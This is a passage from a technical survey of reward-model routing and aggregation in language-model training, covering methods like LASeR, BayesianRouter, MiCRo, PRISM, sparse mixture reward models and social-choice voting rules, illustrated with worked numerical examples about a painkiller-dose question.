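The DPO loss is low when the policy already favours the response marked as preferred. Suppose the policy favours response y over the alternative by a margin of 1, including the factor β. The loss is −log σ(1) = 0.31 if a reward model ranks y higher and −log σ(−1) = 1.31 if it ranks y lower. A reward model that ranks y higher therefore receives a higher bandit reward regardless of which response is better, and the bandit becomes more likely to use it on similar inputs.

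The margin measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, so in BayesianRouter it is zero at the start and either label gives a loss of 0.69. After that, it depends on the labels the policy has already learned from. If a reward model that favours frank answers happens to label the first few questions about medicine doses, the policy shifts towards frankness. On the next such question, the frank label has the lower loss, so the model that chose it gets a higher bandit reward. If a cautious model had labelled those first few questions, the bandit rewards would have favoured caution. Better estimates of the expected bandit reward don't remove this effect, because the rewards depend on the order in which the reward models were chosen.

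LASeR measures the loss after the policy has trained on the batch, which weakens the effect. The DPO gradient is larger for a label that contradicts the policy's ranking. In the example above, it is 0.73 for that label and 0.27 for the label that matches the ranking. If the step moves the margin by those amounts, the two losses become 0.84 and 0.25, and the gap falls from 1.00 to 0.59. A single step would have to move the margin by more than 3 to close the gap. On reasoning tasks, LASeR's loss has a second term that is low when the policy assigns the preferred response a high probability, which also rewards agreement with the policy.

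Nguyen and colleagues defend the bandit's reward by arguing that a low loss after training means the reward model's labels helped the policy separate good responses from bad ones, while uninformative or inconsistent rankings would leave the loss high. They add that the policy can already partly tell which response is better because it has learned from good examples before DPO begins. To support this, they subtracted the log-probability that Llama 3 8B gives the rejected response from the one it gives the chosen response for each labelled pair in RewardBench. In their figure, the differences are centred near zero, with slightly more of them positive.

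The point about inconsistent labels is a good one. With random noise added to the reward models' scores, LASeR lost 0.55 points of accuracy on maths problems, compared with 1.6 for a method that used the models in a fixed order. Consistent labels can still be wrong, though. A reward model that always preferred the longer response would be easy to learn from and would give the bandit high rewards. The figure only weakly supports the argument, since a distribution centred near zero means that the policy's own preference is a poor guide on many pairs.

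The LASeR paper also tests a bandit reward equal to the accuracy of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. With this reward, the policy's average fell from 76.3% to 73.9%, lower than when reward models were chosen at random. One possible reason is that the bandit reward is often zero, because both responses in a pair are right or both are wrong. Even so, if LASeR worked mainly by finding the reward model with the most accurate labels, rewarding the bandit for accuracy should probably do better than random choice.

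Some of Wu and Lu's results are more favourable to the DPO loss. They replayed 2,939 labelled pairs from RewardBench 2 as though the policy had written them, which let them check each choice against a label. For one version of the bandit, they ran every reward model on each pair and gave a reward of 1 if the chosen model's loss was no higher than the average, and 0 otherwise. On a disputed pair, this rewards agreement with the policy. Without an offline stage, this bandit picked a model with the right label 87.7% of the time, against 85.7% with the usual reward and 84.5% for random choice. Agreement with the policy can therefore indicate accuracy when the pool is mostly right, as these four models were, but not when each side is right by its own standard.

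### What routing accuracy measures

On the replayed pairs, the bandit alone reached 85.7%, the offline stage alone 87.9%, and both together 88.2%. The bandit thus added 0.3 points, or about nine pairs, to what the router had learned offline from labels.

Wu and Lu tested the offline stage more closely on two sets of pairs, leaving out any pair that all four reward models got wrong. On 1,723 pairs from HelpSteer3, whose training data the router had learned from, the router picked a model that labeled the pair correctly 90.31% of the time. Majority vote was right on 83.17%, and the best single model was right on 81.43%, almost 9 points below the router. On 2,939 pairs from RewardBench 2, which came from a different source than its training data, the router scored 87.92% and the best single model 87.65%, a difference of about eight pairs.

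| Domain of RewardBench 2 | Offline router | Best single model for that domain |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 84.9 | 84.3 (GRM-Llama) |
| Precise instruction following | 65.6 | 70.9 (Skywork-Qwen) |
| Maths | 86.8 | 90.1 (Skywork-Qwen) |
| Safety | 96.2 | 97.6 (GRM-Gemma) |
| Focus | 92.1 | 95.7 (GRM-Llama) |

A written rule that sent each domain to its best model would have scored about 89.6% overall, more than the router. That score is inflated because the best models were picked using the test data, and applying the rule would require knowing each prompt's domain and having some labelled examples to find the best model. But the rule would be short, and anyone could check why a safety question went to GRM-Gemma.

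These percentages are a suitable measure for error disagreements, where a label can be verified. For the painkiller question, a score of 90.31% on HelpSteer3 shows only that the router is good at finding the reward model whose preferences match those annotators' standard.

Maximising accuracy also teaches a router to follow the majority when annotators disagree. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer the cautious answer to questions like this one, 40% prefer the frank answer, and each label comes from one annotator. A router that always picks the cautious reward model matches 60% of the labels. A router that picks the cautious model 60% of the time and the frank one 40% of the time matches only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. Training for accuracy therefore favours the first router, although the second reflects the annotators' views more closely. If the dataset records only the majority's choice,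 the first router scores 100% and the minority's preference isn't measured at all.

### A conflict with one verdict

Nguyen and colleagues present choosing a single reward model as a way of "avoiding conflicts". They measured how consistently pairs of reward models preferred the same response on MMLU questions. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and random choices would score about 0.5. Qwen's model scored 0.77 with Zephyr's, 0.58 with Eurus and 0.43 with OLMo. The models disagreed even more on WildChat.

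The policy never receives two opposite labels for one pair, even when the reward models would disagree. If Qwen's model would have scored one response higher and OLMo's the other, choosing Qwen's model settles the conflict as a vote would. Unlike in a vote, OLMo's model never scores the pair, so the training logs contain no sign of the disagreement.

When two reward models disagree on a query, Thompson sampling can pick a different one each time the query comes up. Suppose the frank reward model has an expected bandit reward of 0.52 on the painkiller question and the cautious one 0.50, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The frank model then draws the higher value about 56% of the time. Each time, the policy learns from a single hard label that doesn't show the choice was close to a coin toss.

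The comparison with averaging doesn't show that conflict hurt the averaged scores. The reward models in LASeR's pool score a response by its log-probability, and one model's scores may vary far more than another's and so dominate the average. Training only on the pairs with the most agreement avoids both the conflict and the scale problem, and it came within a point of LASeR. It takes more compute, because every model has to score every pair.

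*When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026) argues that the validity of an evaluation depends on both the judge and the rule that uses its score, and it tests the rule by changing it while keeping the judge and the candidates fixed. The LASeR and BayesianRouter papers make similar comparisons, but they report averages over all prompts rather than results for the pairs on which the reward models disagree, where the rule matters most. A developer with four reward models could keep a partial record of these disagreements by running the three unselected models on a random 1% of pairs. This would add only 3% to the number of scoring calls and would show which disagreements the router was settling and which models' preferences it followed.

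### Routers for reward models and judges since late 2025

Several newer routers no longer use the DPO loss as a reward signal for routing. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a fast reward model for most pairs and sends the uncertain ones to a slower language model that reasons before it decides. The extra computation can be worthwhile. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, DeepSeek-R1 picks the right response 78.9% of the time, compared with 46.6% for a leading reward model.

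Xu and colleagues' router separates two kinds of uncertainty. One comes from a lack of training data. They measure it with almost the same expression as LinUCB's bonus, so a pair unlike anything in the training set scores high and goes to the judge. The other is inherent in human preference and shows up as a predicted difference near zero between the two responses. The router doesn't send a pair to the judge because of this second kind, since they expect a stronger judge to add little.

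This comes close to treating errors and value disagreements differently. A pair with a predicted difference near zero also has little effect on training, so the policy isn't pushed hard towards either side. The prediction is the weak point, because ordinary reward models tend to favour one response decisively even when annotators are split, as *Diverging Preferences* found. A divisive question on an unfamiliar subject would also still go to the judge, which would decide it alone.

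*RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the bandit with a language-model agent. For each query, the agent picks a scoring tool from a library. If none is suitable, it downloads a reward model from the internet or writes a program to check the answer. The researchers tested the agent's choices on about 400 prompts from RewardBench 2, with 50 reward models available. With GPT-5.1 as the agent, the chosen model was right 90.4% of the time, compared with 87.2% for the best single model and 93.5% for a perfect choice every time. On safety, the agent did slightly worse than the best single model, apparently by one prompt.

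They also compared RLAR with written rules that assigned a reward to each task, such as matching the known answer in maths and running tests on code. A Qwen policy averaged 47.2 with RLAR and 44.4 with the written rules. Feng and colleagues attribute some of this gain to the agent's programs, which added test cases and format checks that the simple rules lacked. But the agent relies on the descriptions that developers publish with their reward models, and the researchers warn that exaggerated descriptions could mislead it. A developer might also describe a model as good at safety without specifying whose idea of safety they mean, so the agent would have to guess.

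*CARE-RL* (Zhang, Wu and Lu, June 2026), which shares authors with BayesianRouter, routes between ways of judging instead of between reward models. It trains one language model to read a prompt and choose either an overall judgement, which suits a story, or a list of weighted criteria, which suits a travel plan with a budget. The model writes down the standard before scoring every response to that prompt by it. For the painkiller question, a developer could check whether "states the dose at which harm begins" is on the list and how much it counts. The developer could dispute that far more easily than a vector of bandit weights. But the model writes the criteria itself, after learning from 10,000 examples generated by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so nobody has approved the standard for any particular prompt.

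*Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) routes judges for evaluation rather than training, and its router produces a plan that people can read before they use it. The developer labels a small set of examples and names the groups of prompts that matter. The method then adds a judge only if doing so reduces the current panel's error on held-out examples by more than a set threshold. It puts judges that help everywhere on the main panel, calls those that help only on a named group for that group alone, and drops those that add nothing. The plan records which judges failed the threshold.

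On LLMBar, a test with deliberately misleading responses, routing raised accuracy from 66.9% with a flat panel of all seven judges to 73.3% with an average of 3.5 judges. A trained combination of all seven had a lower prediction error than routing, and the gap was wider on RewardBench, so Zhu and colleagues recommend using every judge in such cases. The routes were less stable than the scores. The judge most often assigned to a group of LLMBar prompts typically appeared in only five or six of ten random splits of the data. Two developers with different samples of the same labels could therefore get similar accuracy from plans that send the same question to different judges.

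## MiCRo and sparse mixtures: what learned routers contain when examined

The bandit routers choose among reward models that people have already trained and named. A mixture reward model learns its experts and its router from preference pairs alone, so developers don't have to pay for ratings of separate qualities like those used to train ArmoRM. But nobody decides what each expert should represent, so someone has to examine the trained model to find out. Researchers who did so in 2026 found that ordinary mixtures gave every expert nearly the same weight on every prompt. They also built a mixture with more distinct experts, and 50 examples were enough to reverse many of its verdicts.

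### One reward model for two groups

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, prove that a single Bradley–Terry model has an error it can't remove when people belong to groups with different preferences. They assume that each of K groups supplies at least a share ρ of the labels for every prompt. The loss of any single reward model is then at least

2ρK × (variance between the groups' preferences) + (loss that remains when the groups are known).

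Suppose half of the labellers favour the frank answer to the painkiller question by 2 points and half favour the guarded answer by 2 points. Each labeller picks their own side's answer 88% of the time, so each answer wins half of all comparisons. A single model can do no better than score the answers equally, which gives a loss of 0.69. A model that knew each labeller's group would have a loss of 0.37. The variance of the two probabilities, 0.88 and 0.12, is 0.145, so the bound is 2 × 0.5 × 2 × 0.145 + 0.37, or about 0.66. (The published formula uses the variance of the score gaps, which would put the bound above 8 here, so the probabilities must be what it means.)

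Adding a second expert doesn't remove this error. If one expert favours the frank answer by 2 points, the other favours the guarded answer by 2 points, and each has half the weight, the mixture also predicts 50% and has a loss of 0.69. It can do better only if the input shows which group the label came from. The prompt sometimes indicates the group, but here both groups answered the same question.

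Anonymous labels also hide how strongly each group feels. Suppose 60% of users favour the frank answer by 4 points and 40% favour the guarded one by 10. The average reward favours the guarded answer by 1.6 points, but the frank answer wins 59% of comparisons. If the 40% favoured the guarded answer by only 5 points, the average would favour the frank answer, which would still win 59% of comparisons. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that nobody can recover the average reward from such data. DPO instead ranks responses by Borda count, which measures how often each beats the alternatives.

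### MiCRo's two stages

MiCRo starts from a frozen reward model with 3 billion parameters. The first stage adds several linear scoring heads, which are the experts, and a small router that reads the prompt x and gives head k a weight f_k(x). Training minimises

loss = −log Σ f_k(x) × σ(r_k(chosen) − r_k(rejected)).

The sum averages the heads' predicted probabilities, so one head can account for a pair that another ranks wrongly, which allows the heads to specialise. A second term pushes the weights towards equality so that no head dominates.

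Shen and colleagues tested the heads on RPR, a synthetic dataset of response pairs in which each response is better by a different criterion. The table shows how often two of MiCRo's ten heads picked the response that was better by the stated criterion.

| Criterion | Single reward model | Head 4 | Head 8 | MiCRo after both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 47.2 | 100.0 | 28.3 | 91.7 |
| Factual accuracy | 42.3 | 95.8 | 31.0 | 85.6 |
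| Scientific rigour | 33.3 | 95.2 | 21.4 | 81.2 |
| Linguistic creativity | 86.5 | 27.9 | 95.2 | 85.6 |
| Humour | 88.1 | 34.5 | 95.2 | 91.1 |

The researchers did not assign criteria to the heads, but heads 4 and 8 still learned nearly opposite preferences. However, the researchers had prepared the training data to contain such conflicts by leaving out pairs on which every criterion favoured the same response.

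In the second stage, the heads stay fixed and the router learns when to use each one. It now also reads a description of what the user wants, such as "provides clear and easy-to-follow instructions". For each labelled pair, an algorithm called Hedge sets a target for every head:

target weight ∝ current weight × e^(−L/τ),

where L is −log of the probability that the head gives to the labelled response. The constant τ is tiny, 0.001 or less. If one head gives the labelled response a probability of 0.52 and another gives it 0.50, the first head's target grows by a factor of e^39 relative to the second's. Almost all the target weight therefore goes to the head that most strongly favours the labelled response. The router then learns to predict these targets from the prompt and the description.

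With only fifty examples per criterion, MiCRo averaged 82.2% on the nine RPR criteria, compared with 65.9% for the single reward model. When the first stage used preference-700K, a large pool of ordinary preference datasets, MiCRo's lead shrank to 1.1 points (81.1% against 80.0%). Much of its advantage thus seems to depend on training pairs chosen for their conflicts.

### PRISM: is it disagreement or doubt?

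A mixture also needs some way to avoid treating careless labels as a group's preference. Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, try to separate valid differences between annotators from what they call epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity or a lack of expertise. Each of PRISM's experts outputs two numbers for a response, a mean score μ and a standard deviation s between 0.3 and 5. The expert's probability that the first response wins is approximately

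σ( (μ1 − μ2) / √(1 + (π/8)(s1² + s2²)) ).

If an expert scores one response 2 points higher than another and both standard deviations are 0.3, it predicts an 87% chance that the higher-scored response wins, compared with 61% if both are 5. Larger standard deviations also slow learning. When the label contradicts the expert's 2-point lead, the gradient on its mean scores is about six times smaller with standard deviations of 5 than with 0.3. PRISM trains its experts this way with equal weights, then freezes them and trains a router.

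PRISM averaged 83.2% on RPR, one point above MiCRo, and its experts split into two groups with opposite preferences. Its uncertainty was 25% higher on RewardBench than on its training dataset, so the uncertainty seems to reflect unfamiliar input. Policies trained on PRISM's scores kept improving in tests where policies trained on a single reward model soon got worse.

PRISM separates value disagreement from labelling error less cleanly than its design suggests. Zhou and colleagues prove that training raises an expert's uncertainty whenever the label contradicts its ranking, whether the labeller was careless or sincerely held another view. In their example, a user asks for a dark joke and the label favours the funny, risky answer over the safe, boring one. The safety expert's uncertainty is then high, even though the disagreement is about values. PRISM's reward for policy training gives uncertain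 experts less influence, so the safety expert counts for less.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that no method can make this separation for a single question using only anonymous forced choices. The table gives three possible explanations for an even split among labellers over the painkiller answers, and the extra data needed to tell them apart.

| Explanation | Two labellers disagree | One labeller asked twice disagrees with themselves | Labellers who would abstain |
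|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks a side more or less at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always prefer frankness and half always prefer caution | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference, but the form requires one | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Ordinary preference data shows the same even split whether the cause is noise, lasting disagreement or missing preferences. A developer should probably average out the noise in the first case, offer different answers to different users in the second, and ask for more information in the third. Asking labellers the same question again reveals lasting disagreement, and letting them abstain reveals missing preferences. Saravanan and colleagues tested this only on simulated data, and they assume that a labeller's second answer is independent of the first, but a real labeller might remember the first answer.

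MiCRo and PRISM can combine evidence from many questions, which may help them find groups whose preferences recur. But the groups they find then depend on their assumptions about how such groups behave.

### Routers that hardly route

Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Reward Models Learn Interpretable and Specialized Experts*, examined what mixture models learn from Reddit questions and answers. The questions fall into four categories (academic, professional, cooking and fiction), but the models were trained without the category labels. An ordinary mixture, MiCRo's first stage and the researchers' own sparse mixture each had five experts and used the same frozen language model.

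An entropy score measures how evenly each router spread its weights, from 0 (one expert gets all the weight) to 1 (all experts get equal shares). The ordinary mixture scored 0.996 and MiCRo 1.000. Each expert therefore had about 20% of the weight whether the question was about electron shells or garlic. For MiCRo this is partly by design, since its first stage rewards equal weights.

The experts were also nearly interchangeable. In larger, 20-expert mixtures trained on preference-700K, an expert in either model was on average less than 0.1 points more accurate than the others on the prompts where the router gave it the most weight. A uniform router settles every disagreement between its experts by averaging their outputs.

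To get experts with distinct roles, Wang and colleagues added three terms to the training loss:

- Local sparsity is the entropy of the weights for each prompt. Lowering it makes the router favour a few experts at a time.
- Global balance is minus the entropy of the average weights over a batch of prompts. Lowering it keeps all the experts in use.
- Expert diversity is the average squared correlation between two experts' score gaps (chosen response minus rejected). Lowering it makes the experts judge differently.

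With two experts and two prompts, weights of (1, 0) for the first prompt and (0, 1) for the second satisfy the first two terms perfectly. Weights of (1, 0) for both prompts satisfy local sparsity but leave one expert idle.

Expert purity measures whether the router's choices match the hidden categories. For each expert, the researchers took the 50 test questions on which it had the most weight and counted how many came from its main category. Academic questions make up 41% of the test set, so an expert labelled academic would score about 41% by chance. Purity rose from 60.8% in an ordinary mixture to 84.8% in the sparse one, but the sparse mixture was less accurate, at 70.2% compared with 72.9% and 72.6% for the two other mixtures.

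The next table shows the effect of adding the terms one by one, in a separate single run.

| Terms added | Entropy per prompt | Entropy of average weights | Correlation between experts | Purity (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.991 | 0.993 | 0.556 | 74.4 | 70.7 |
| Sparsity | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.743 | 54.8 | 70.2 |
| Sparsity and balance | 0.087 | 0.984 | 0.782 | 43.2 | 71.4 |
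| All three | 0.200 | 0.986 | 0.011 | 85.6 | 69.6 |

With only a sparsity term, the router sent every prompt to one expert. Adding a balance term made it use all five experts and appear decisive, but the experts mostly agreed, so its choices made little difference. Only the diversity term gave the experts separate roles.

Purity is a noisy measure and can mislead. The mixture without added terms had a purity of 74.4% in this run, compared with 60.8% in the main comparison, even though its weights were almost uniform. With another setting, purity reached 92.0% while one expert received nearly all the weight. Purity is based on how prompts rank by weight, so it can be high even when the differences in weight are tiny.

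The sparse router also doesn't always give the most weight to the most accurate expert. On academic questions, the expert with the most weight was right 65.8% of the time, while the expert labelled fiction, which had less weight, was right 69.5% of the time. Wang and colleagues attribute most of the lost accuracy to such mismatches.

### Steering by hand

Wang and colleagues changed the experts' weights by hand to test whether an expert affects the verdict, since a pattern in the weights doesn't prove that it does. They trained mixtures of ten experts on RPR with the desired attribute stated in the prompt, then removed that statement for the test. For each attribute, such as creativity, they found the expert whose 100 highest-weighted validation examples included that attribute most often. They set that expert's weight to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 and scaled the other weights so that the total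 was 1.

Two rates measure how adding the expert changes the model's verdicts. The desired flip rate is the share of wrong verdicts that become right, judged by the chosen attribute, and the undesired flip rate is the share of right verdicts that become wrong. A method that changed verdicts at random would raise both.

The sparse mixture had the highest desired flip rate. It averaged 4.2 points above the strongest alternative and exceeded 60% when the chosen expert had all the weight. Its undesired flip rate stayed low. Choosing an expert at random also changed many verdicts, so part of the effect comes from differences among the experts. Choosing the expert by attribute improved the result further, which is evidence that the routing patterns contain some accurate information about what the experts do.

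### Fifty examples and a new set of priorities

The most direct evidence that a router can encode priorities comes from an experiment that changed only the router. Wang and colleagues took mixtures trained on preference-700K, froze the experts, and used Hedge to update the router on 50 examples of a single RPR attribute. They did this separately for each of seven attributes. The table gives accuracy by each attribute's own standard.

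| Attribute | Sparse mixture before | Sparse mixture after | Ordinary mixture after | ArmoRM after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic creativity | 30.8 | 74.0 | 42.3 | 21.2 |
| User-friendliness | 40.5 | 55.1 | 44.2 | 42.3 |
| Humour | 29.8 | 80.6 | 36.5 | 14.3 |
| Scientific rigour | 75.0 | 82.5 | 81.7 | 84.5 |
| Storytelling | 40.0 | 68.8 | 51.7 | 32.5 |
| Creativity | 29.2 | 60.2 | 28.7 | 23.6 |
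| Factual accuracy | 78.9 | 83.6 | 89.2 | 81.7 |
| Average | 46.3 | 72.1 | 53.5 | 42.9 |

Before the update, the sparse mixture usually preferred the more rigorous response to the funnier one. Afterwards, it used the same experts with a router trained on humour examples, and picked the funnier response 80.6% of the time. The average rose by 25.8 points, and five examples were enough for a gain of about 14 points. The ordinary mixture gained 9.6 points and ArmoRM gained 0.6.

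Despite ArmoRM's tiny gain, its gate may contain priorities. Its accuracy didn't change on five of the seven attributes, so the update may not have moved the gate far enough to affect the verdicts. A router can also promote only preferences that some expert already has, and none of ArmoRM's 19 objectives measures humour or storytelling.

As with ArmoRM's gate, the priorities before adaptation came from the training data. Wang and colleagues also trained single reward models, with no router, on the same language model but different data, and changing the dataset reversed the priority between factuality and humor. The model trained on preference-700K picked the more factual response 85.9% of the time and the funnier one 30.2%. The model trained on LMArena, a collection of votes by users who compare chatbots, picked the more factual response 25.4% of the time and the funnier one 89.3%.

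The sparse mixture's advantage was smaller on the LMArena data. It scored 79.2%, against 78.7% for the ordinary mixture and 80.0% for HyRe, an ensemble of reward models with adjustable weights. On five simulated users, whose preferences were weighted blends of ten reward models, the sparse mixture gained 2.5 points while the ordinary mixture and MiCRo each lost a little. The adaptation also carried over to a policy. When Wang and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the creativity-adapted reward, a judge preferred it for creativity in 53.0% of comparisons, against 45.5% for a policy trained on the unadapted reward.

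Wang and colleagues warn that the same flexibility could let someone bypass safety constraints or reinforce harmful and addictive behaviour, and they recommend ethical review before deployment. Suppose a router combines two experts, one that scores refusing a dangerous request 3 points above answering it and another that scores answering 1 point above refusing. Refusal scores higher overall as long as the first expert has more than 25% of the weight. If a user's examples of dark humour lower that weight from 40% to 20%, and the change carries over to dangerous requests, answering scores higher. Checking the experts alone would not reveal the problem, because they are frozen and only the weights have changed.

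Shen and colleagues did not measure safety after updating MiCRo's router, but *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) measured it after fine-tuning reward models to individual preferences. On two of three datasets, the models predicted those preferences much better but became substantially worse at safety and reasoning. On the third, summaries of Reddit posts, there was little to personalise and little changed. This method altered the reward model itself, so a router update may not cause a loss of the same size. Shen and colleagues also warn that MiCRo's heads could learn harmful preferences because nobody supervises what the heads learn.

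### Contribution contrast

Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Routing Weights*, a follow-up from August, that a router's weights show which prompts an expert receives, not how it judges the responses. An expert that handles legal questions might favour citations of statutes or blunt advice to sue, and the weights would not show which.

Their method, called CoCo, looks for the pairs on which an expert affects the final score most. An expert's contribution to a response's score is its weight times the score it gives. The contribution contrast is the size of the difference between its contributions to the two responses:

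contrast = weight × |score of response 1 − score of response 2|.

The table applies this to the painkiller question, with invented numbers. A positive lead favours the frank answer.

| Expert | Weight | Lead of the frank answer | Weight × lead | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| B | 0.3 | −1.5 | −0.45 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Total | 1.0 | | −0.13 | |

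The guarded answer wins by 0.13. Expert A has the largest weight and expert C has the largest lead, but both favour the frank answer. Expert B has the largest contrast and decides the verdict.

Wang and colleagues compared three ways of finding an expert's most important pairs in one model. When they selected pairs by contribution contrast (CoCo), the expert and the whole model preferred the same response 93.4% of the time. This fell to 85.6% when they selected by the expert's scores alone and 77.9% by routing weight. The comparison is somewhat biased towards CoCo because they had trained this model to have sparse and varied contributions.

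CoCo's descriptions are also more useful than those based on routing weights. Routing weights identified an expert for people seeking legal advice, while CoCo found one that favours legal answers with statutes and practical steps. In the model trained on preference-700K, CoCo found an expert that prefers detailed explanations to refusals. Raising that expert's weight makes refusals less likely to win, which a list of its usual topics would not reveal.

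CoCo has limits, some of which Wang and colleagues state. High agreement alone proves little, because when they removed the three training terms, agreement rose to 99.8% even though the experts became almost identical and removing one changed only 0.02% of verdicts. With ten or fewer experts, the model may rely mainly on one of them. Even in the main model, removing an expert changed only 7.9% of the verdicts tested, so most verdicts had support from other experts. A language model wrote the experts' descriptions, and it gave three of the 20 experts in one model the same description, exact adherence to output format.

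### Testing a router where its experts disagree

A developer with access to the experts' scores could run tests based on these experiments on any router. The most informative pairs are those on which the experts disagree. If every expert prefers the same response, any set of non-negative weights gives the same verdict, so the pair can't be used to infer how much weight the router gives each expert. For this reason, routers with similar average accuracy can still differ greatly. The three mixtures trained on preference-700K scored between 83.8% and 84.8%, although the sparse one routed completely differently.

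On the disputed pairs, the developer can remove one expert at a time, scale up the remaining weights and see whether the verdict changes. In the painkiller example, removing B makes the frank answer win by 0.46, while removing A or C doesn't change the verdict. In one of the sparse mixtures, two experts for harmful requests had weights with a correlation of 0.96, so removing either might have little effect because the other would compensate. The developer should remove experts this similar together.

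As with ArmoRM, the developer can also find the weight at which the verdict changes. If A and C split the remaining weight in the same ratio as before, the guarded answer wins whenever B has more than 23%. The router gave B 30%. The developer should repeat the test with randomly chosen experts, as Wang and colleagues did, to check that the effect is specific to B.

Finally, the developer can compare the router's result with the result from equal weights. In this example, the frank answer would win by 0.23 under equal weights, so the router reversed the result. Sorting the reversed pairs by subject and by the expert that decided them would show which expert's standard the router applies to medical questions, and people could then judge whether they want that standard.

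## One disagreement under every rule, and who decided in each case

Suppose a chatbot has three possible answers to the question about exceeding the packet dose of a painkiller. Answer A gives the figure and the warning signs, B refers the user to a pharmacist, and C is warm and reassuring but gives only some of the details. Three reward models score the answers from 0 to 1, and we assume for now that the scores share a common scale.

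| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | User approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.95 |

Each answer leads on one score, so all three lie on the Pareto front. The next table applies seven rules to the same nine numbers.

| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 × helpfulness + 0.3 × safety | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.57 | A |
| Helpfulness × safety | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.30 | B |
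| Majority vote (head-to-head wins) | 1 | 0 | 2 | C |
| Borda count | 3 | 2 | 4 | C |
| Best worst score | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | C |
| Gate with weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.65 | A |
| Gate with weights 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.57 | B |

In the first row, A gets 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75. In the majority vote, each reward model has one vote on each pair of responses. C beats A on safety and approval, and beats B on helpfulness and approval, so C wins both comparisons. The Borda count gives 2 points for each first place and 1 for each second place, so C gets 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. The first gate gives A a score of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.72. All three safety scores are above 0.15, so Llama 2's rule would pick A on an untagged prompt and B on a tagged one.

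The choice of scores matters as much as the choice of rule. Without the approval score, every head-to-head contest is a tie and all three answers have a Borda count of 2. If a developer includes the approval score when multiplying the scores, C wins with 0.285, ahead of A with 0.18 and B with 0.135.

Social choice theory studies such rules, usually with people as the voters. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that principles can also be voters. The product of the scores is then what economists call Nash welfare. It favours balanced scores, so 2 and 2 beat 3 and 1 even though the sums are equal. Doubling every safety score doesn't change the ranking by product, but adding a constant to each can. Majority vote and Borda count use only ranks, so neither change affects them. But they also ignore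 the size of a lead, so B's 0.4 lead over C on safety counts no more than C's 0.1 lead over B on helpfulness.

### What ordinary reward training computes

A single reward model also applies a voting rule when its labellers disagree. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by Borda count, which here means a response's average win rate against the others. At the lowest loss, the model's predicted average win rate for each response equals the real one. The predicted rate rises with the score, so a response that wins more often gets a higher score. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a model that can give any response any score.

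Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot that could mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 20% of users would gain 10 points from hearing about it and 80% would lose 1 point because it slightly annoys them. Mentioning the grant brings an average gain of 1.2 points but loses 80% of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. The researchers add that the opposite policy, catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences, could be quite dangerous.

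Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters in which three well-known rules pick three different winners.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | X | Y | Z |
| 4 | X | Z | Y |
| 9 | Y | Z | X |
| 4 | Z | X | Y |
| 2 | Z | Y | X |

- Under Borda count, Z wins with 25 points, ahead of Y with 24 and X with 20.
- Instant runoff eliminates Z, which has the fewest first places, and X then beats Y by 12 votes to 11.
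- Head to head, X beats Y by 12 to 11, Y beats Z by 13 to 10, and Z beats X by 15 to 8. The ranked-pairs rule breaks this cycle by dropping the narrowest result, so Y wins.

A reward model trained on every voter's comparisons would put Z first, although 13 of the 23 prefer Y to Z. Many developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), this replaces Borda count with the Copeland rule, which counts head-to-head wins. In this example, all three options would tie with one win each. Merging the labels can therefore change which answer a model learns to prefer, even if the developer thinks of it as data cleaning.

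Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) trains a policy that no other policy can beat in more than half of comparisons, and does not rely on a single score. For these voters, that policy would answer Y 64% of the time, X 27% and Z 9%. For the painkiller question, with the three reward models as voters, it would always answer C, which beats both alternatives. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) keeps the single score but changes the training loss to follow other voting rules.

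Adding paraphrases of an answer can also change the winner under Borda count, which matters because language models often produce several versions of the same answer. Suppose the chatbot also writes two slightly worse paraphrases of A. With five answers on the list, first place earns 4 points, and A now gets 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 while C gets 1 + 3 + 4 = 8. A wins, although every ranking still puts A and C in the same order. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses with many near-duplicates, but a developer must then define how close two responses have to be to count as near-duplicates.

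Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for ranking three or more options can meet four conditions at once: it always produces a consistent ranking, it ranks one option above another whenever every voter does, it ranks any two options only by how voters compare those two, and no single voter dictates the ranking.

### Unanimity and majority

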